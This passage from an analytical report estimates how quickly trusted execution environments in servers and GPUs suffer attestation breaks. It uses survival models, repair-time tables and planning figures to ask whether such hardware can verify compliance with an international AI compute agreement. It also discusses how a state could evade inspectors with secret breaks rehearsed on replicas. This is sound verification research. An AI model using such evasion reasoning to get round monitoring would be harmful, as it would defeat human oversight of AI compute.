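The last row applies to a cloud customer who trusts the people with physical access to the servers. An inspector has to use the row above it, because the inspected state can open its own servers. At the rate in that row, a new design has an even chance of lasting two years.

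The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the breaks were not independent. TDX's first attestation break came through an SGX enclave that signs TDX's reports, and all four broken designs come from two manufacturers. Embargoes matter less, since allowing for them by ending the observation of the unbroken products six months earlier lowers the 18% only to 16%.

Nvidia's record cannot support a separate forecast, because 3.4 years without a clear break is compatible with a five-year survival chance anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%. Verifying a GPU in a confidential virtual machine also involves the host processor's TEE, so a durable GPU would not be enough to make the whole system durable.

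### A rate that rises after a quiet start

A constant rate may be the wrong model if attackers need time to learn a new design. A simple alternative lets the rate start at zero and rise steadily, which gives

S(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/η)²).

Here η sets how quickly the rate rises. Fitted to the same attestation breaks, it is about 33 months.

| Time since release | No attestation break, constant rate | No attestation break, rising rate |
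|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 88% |
| 2 years | 51% | 60% |
| 3 years | 36% | 31% |
| 5 years | 18% | 4% |

The rising-rate model predicts a lower risk of a break in the first two years than the constant-rate model does, and a much higher risk in the fifth. The constant-rate model fits slightly better, mainly because a voltage attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation a month after release, but four breaks are too few to choose between the models.

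The choice between a constant and a rising break rate matters for hardware that is already on the market when an agreement begins. If a product has gone two years without an attestation break, its chance of lasting three more is 36% under the constant rate, the same as for a new product, but only 7% under the rising rate. Two years without a break is therefore weak evidence that the hardware will last.

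Using two architectures side by side would help if they failed independently. The chance that at least one goes five years without an attestation break would then be 1 − 0.82², or 33%. But DDRop defeated SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with one device, so two server processors with the same kind of memory encryption offer less protection than this figure suggests.

### How much of an agreement's life would be exposed

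Verification can resume after a break if someone repairs the flaw and verifiers enforce the repair. The share of time that hardware has a known, unrepaired flaw therefore depends on how often breaks occur, how long repair takes and how many flaws are permanent.

SGX has the longest record for estimating these rates. Over 9.9 years, six SGX breaks exposed attestation or root keys. Intel could respond to four of them with updates, but it has no full repair for the other two, WireTap and the Gemini Lake key. That is about 0.4 repairable and 0.2 permanent attestation breaks a year.

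If each repairable flaw stays open for *R* years, the chance that none is open at a given moment is e^(−0.4*R*) once the hardware has been in use for at least that long. Permanent flaws accumulate instead. The chance that none has appeared by time *t* is e^(−0.2*t*), and its average over an agreement of *T* years is

(1 − e^(−0.2*T*)) / (0.2*T*).

Over five years this average is 63%, so permanent flaws alone would leave the hardware exposed 37% of the time. The table adds repairable flaws for four repair times and accounts for the hardware starting with no known flaw.

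| Time from disclosure to enforcement | Where the figure comes from | Exposed share, repairable flaws only | Exposed share, with permanent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A fix is ready and verifiers require it at once | 0% | 37% |
| 52 days | Typical manufacturer's median for delivering SGX fixes | 6% | 40% |
| 112 days | First enforcement for ÆPIC Leak | 11% | 44% |
| 1 year | Intel's current default | 30% | 55% |

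Verifiers who accepted Intel's default would spend about 33 months of a five-year agreement relying on hardware with a known flaw. Even enforcing every patch immediately would cut this by only about a third, to 22 months, because the remaining exposure comes from flaws that no patch can repair.

The rate of permanent flaws is the least reliable number in this calculation. The Gemini Lake extraction affected only a family of low-power consumer chips, and excluding it would reduce the exposure under immediate enforcement from 37% to 21%. But both permanent flaws became public after September 2025, so a ten-year average may understate how often such flaws will appear now that researchers have cheap tools for attacking the memory bus.

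Replacing the affected hardware would end the exposure from a permanent flaw, provided the new hardware didn't have the same flaw. Under immediate enforcement, the exposed share would fall from 37% to 17% if replacement took one year, or to 27% if it took two. Replacement would not yet end exposure to memory-bus attacks, because none of today's server TEEs guarantees freshness.

A new design would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, after a five-year agreement that began the same day had expired. Ansari also warns that the countries that dominate chip manufacturing may lose their leverage to impose such features by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic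 one.

### Why the record may be too hopeful

The attackers in the public record are mostly academic groups with small budgets that publish what they find. A state that wanted to cheat would have more access and resources, and it would keep its findings secret.

Google's reviews suggest that better access speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities. In six months of work on TDX 1.5, with Intel's cooperation, reviewers found five vulnerabilities. Outside researchers published three data or attestation breaks of TDX in 3.4 years. The reviewers' rate was more than ten times higher, although the two rates are not directly comparable because an audit finding is easier to produce than a demonstrated attack. A state could obtain similar access by stealing design documents or pressuring a manufacturer within its jurisdiction.

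If a state found breaks in attestation only twice as fast as the public does, the chance of five years without a break would fall from 18% to about 3%.

Secrecy makes the exposure estimates too low as well. All the repair times above start at public disclosure, and a state that finds a flaw for its own use has no reason to disclose it. The flaw stays open until someone else finds it or the hardware is retired. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that a state can rehearse attacks on replicas and use only those that prove reliable. The first attempt that inspectors could notice may therefore be one that the state has already carried out many times on replicas.

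No security certificate fills this gap. ANSSI notes that Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, has no profile for the secure remote execution that TEEs are meant to provide. It also says that manufacturers exclude state-level attackers from their threat models, so their assurances do not cover the attackers who matter most to an inspector.

### Why the record may be too gloomy

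Most of the public record concerns fast, general-purpose processors that run many customers' programs at once. A device built only to monitor or sign could be much simpler. Hurst argues in *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* that a physically separate device avoids the largest class of attacks, which requires the attacker and victim to share a processor.

The 22 breaks since the start of 2024 give a rough idea of how much this could help. Nine exploited the memory bus, three used false interrupts and two exploited processor internals. A small device that kept its secrets on one chip and ran no one else's software should avoid most of these 14. The other eight involved firmware, start-up or root keys, which any device would still have. If attestation breaks fell in the same proportion, to 8/22 of the previous rate, the chance of five years without one would rise from 18% to 54%.

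That estimate is probably optimistic, because a device that attracts serious attackers will face attacks that nobody has needed to try yet. Hardware security modules, dedicated devices for protecting keys, are the closest existing example. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had obtained such a module, they had broken its guarantees.

Phones are a more encouraging comparison. The person trying to defeat an iPhone's secure boot usually owns the phone. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that such "jailbreaks" were common in the early to mid-2010s, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones running software several years out of date. Sustained investment can evidently make a device much harder for its owner to break. But private methods may exist, and a state would be more likely than a hobbyist to have them.

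Guarded sites could also help because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time. If inspectors had an independent 1% chance of noticing each attempt, a state that had to interfere with the equipment every day would have a 97% chance of being caught within a year. Even a break that worked reliably in the laboratory could then be too risky to use.

The protection that guards provide depends on what the attacker has to do on site. An attacker has to keep falsifying the evidence from a network tap for as long as the tap runs, but has to steal an attestation key only once, perhaps before the guards arrive. Gloria Z notes that a state may have physical access to a data centre before an agreement begins. Guards therefore protect attestation only if inspectors can account for the hardware from the factory onwards, or replace its keys after it enters the guarded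 site.

### Shelf life or growing pains?

Hurst reads the record as evidence that hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code on which attestation depends, stay secure for only a limited time. Newer research has broken each generation, and Hurst expects this to continue because shared processor resources and accessible memory are basic to how computers work. Hurst's advice is to assume that the root of trust will eventually fail and to replace secrets often enough that a broken platform no longer holds current ones.

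Replacing secrets would protect an agreement's confidential data better than it would protect honest reporting. If a company changes the key to its model every month, a thief can do little with an old key. But a state that can forge reports can keep forging them after a key change if that change relies on the same broken hardware.

Gloria Z argues that finding many vulnerabilities does not show that the approach is broken. Complex systems always have bugs, and closed designs slow the research that would find them. Years of hostile testing could make physical and side-channel attacks much rarer, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish security chip designs that outsiders can examine. AI companies also have commercial reasons to pay for better TEEs, because many of them sell private AI services that depend on the same hardware.

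Hurst and Gloria Z disagree less than it first appears, and mainly about whether repeated repair will eventually produce hardware that lasts. Hurst uses confidential computing and recommends it as one layer of security among several. Gloria Z accepts that every kind of attack in the record is relevant to a treaty, calls current products unacceptably vulnerable in that setting, and considers trust in the manufacturers' keys a harder problem than the bugs.

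In Gloria Z.'s favour, manufacturers have closed whole classes of attack, as AMD did with SEV-SNP. But almost all recent breaks came through parts of the system that researchers had rarely attacked before, which supports Hurst, at least so far.

Hurst's reading is safer for planning, given an agreement's timetable. Better hardware in the 2030s would not help inspectors who have to rely on chips installed in 2027, because it would not fix the permanent flaws in those chips. Gloria Z's argument is a good reason to fund new designs, but not to assume that they will arrive in time.

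### Planning figures

Negotiators need definite numbers, but the evidence supports only wide ranges. The figures below are for attestation breaks, include physical attacks and use the constant rate. The figures for a separate device are the most speculative, because they assume the reduction to 8/22 and because no such device has a public record in AI verification.

| Planning figure | TEEs already in servers | New TEE that closes the known flaws | Separate, simple device at a guarded site |
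|---|---|---|---|
| Life before the first attestation break, at even odds | None | 2 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Life before the first attestation break, with 75% confidence | None | 10 months | 2 years and 4 months |
| Deadline from disclosure to enforcement, if an update exists | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Yearly reserve for replacement | Full cost at the start, once a sound product exists | 20% of the full cost | 20% of a much smaller cost |

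**Assumed life.** The 75% figure is a better basis for scheduling reviews than the even-odds figure, under which half of all designs would fail before their first review. Under the 75% figure, a new TEE would need a full security review within ten months of release. The assumed life should start at the product's first sale, not its installation under the agreement, because attackers can start work as soon as they can buy the product.

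**Deadline for repair.** A 60-day limit would keep the exposure from repairable flaws to about 6% of a five-year agreement. This is demanding because the median delivery time for SGX fixes was already 52 days. Manufacturers would have to commit to faster delivery, and verifiers would have to request Intel's early reference data instead of the default. Reports from machines that missed the deadline would no longer count as evidence, so inspectors would have to check those machines another way. Missing the deadline would not automatically be a violation.

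At 0.2 permanent flaws a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 64%, with an interval of 12% to 97%. Setting aside a fifth of the replacement cost each year would cover the expected bill. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so the yearly reserve for a fleet of that size would be $24 billion. The reserve would be much lower if the flaw lay only in the host processors, as with TEE.fail.

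Separate devices would be far cheaper to replace. The working draft's target is to keep the cost of monitoring below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For the same fleet, the 10% limit is $12 billion, with a yearly reserve of $2.4 billion, and the 1% limit is $1.2 billion, with a yearly reserve of $240 million. These are design targets, not manufacturers' prices, but even if the devices cost twice the higher target, replacing them would cost a fifth as much as replacing the chips.

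Spending more cannot shorten the wait for a sound replacement, so an agreement would need another way to verify compliance in the meantime. If two independent methods were each unreliable 40% of the time, both would be unreliable at once 16% of the time. Inspections and network taps would complement a TEE better than a second TEE would, because a new attack on memory encryption would not affect them. The agreement could specify that any public attestation break automatically triggers more frequent inspections, so that the parties would not have to negotiate them after the hardware had failed.
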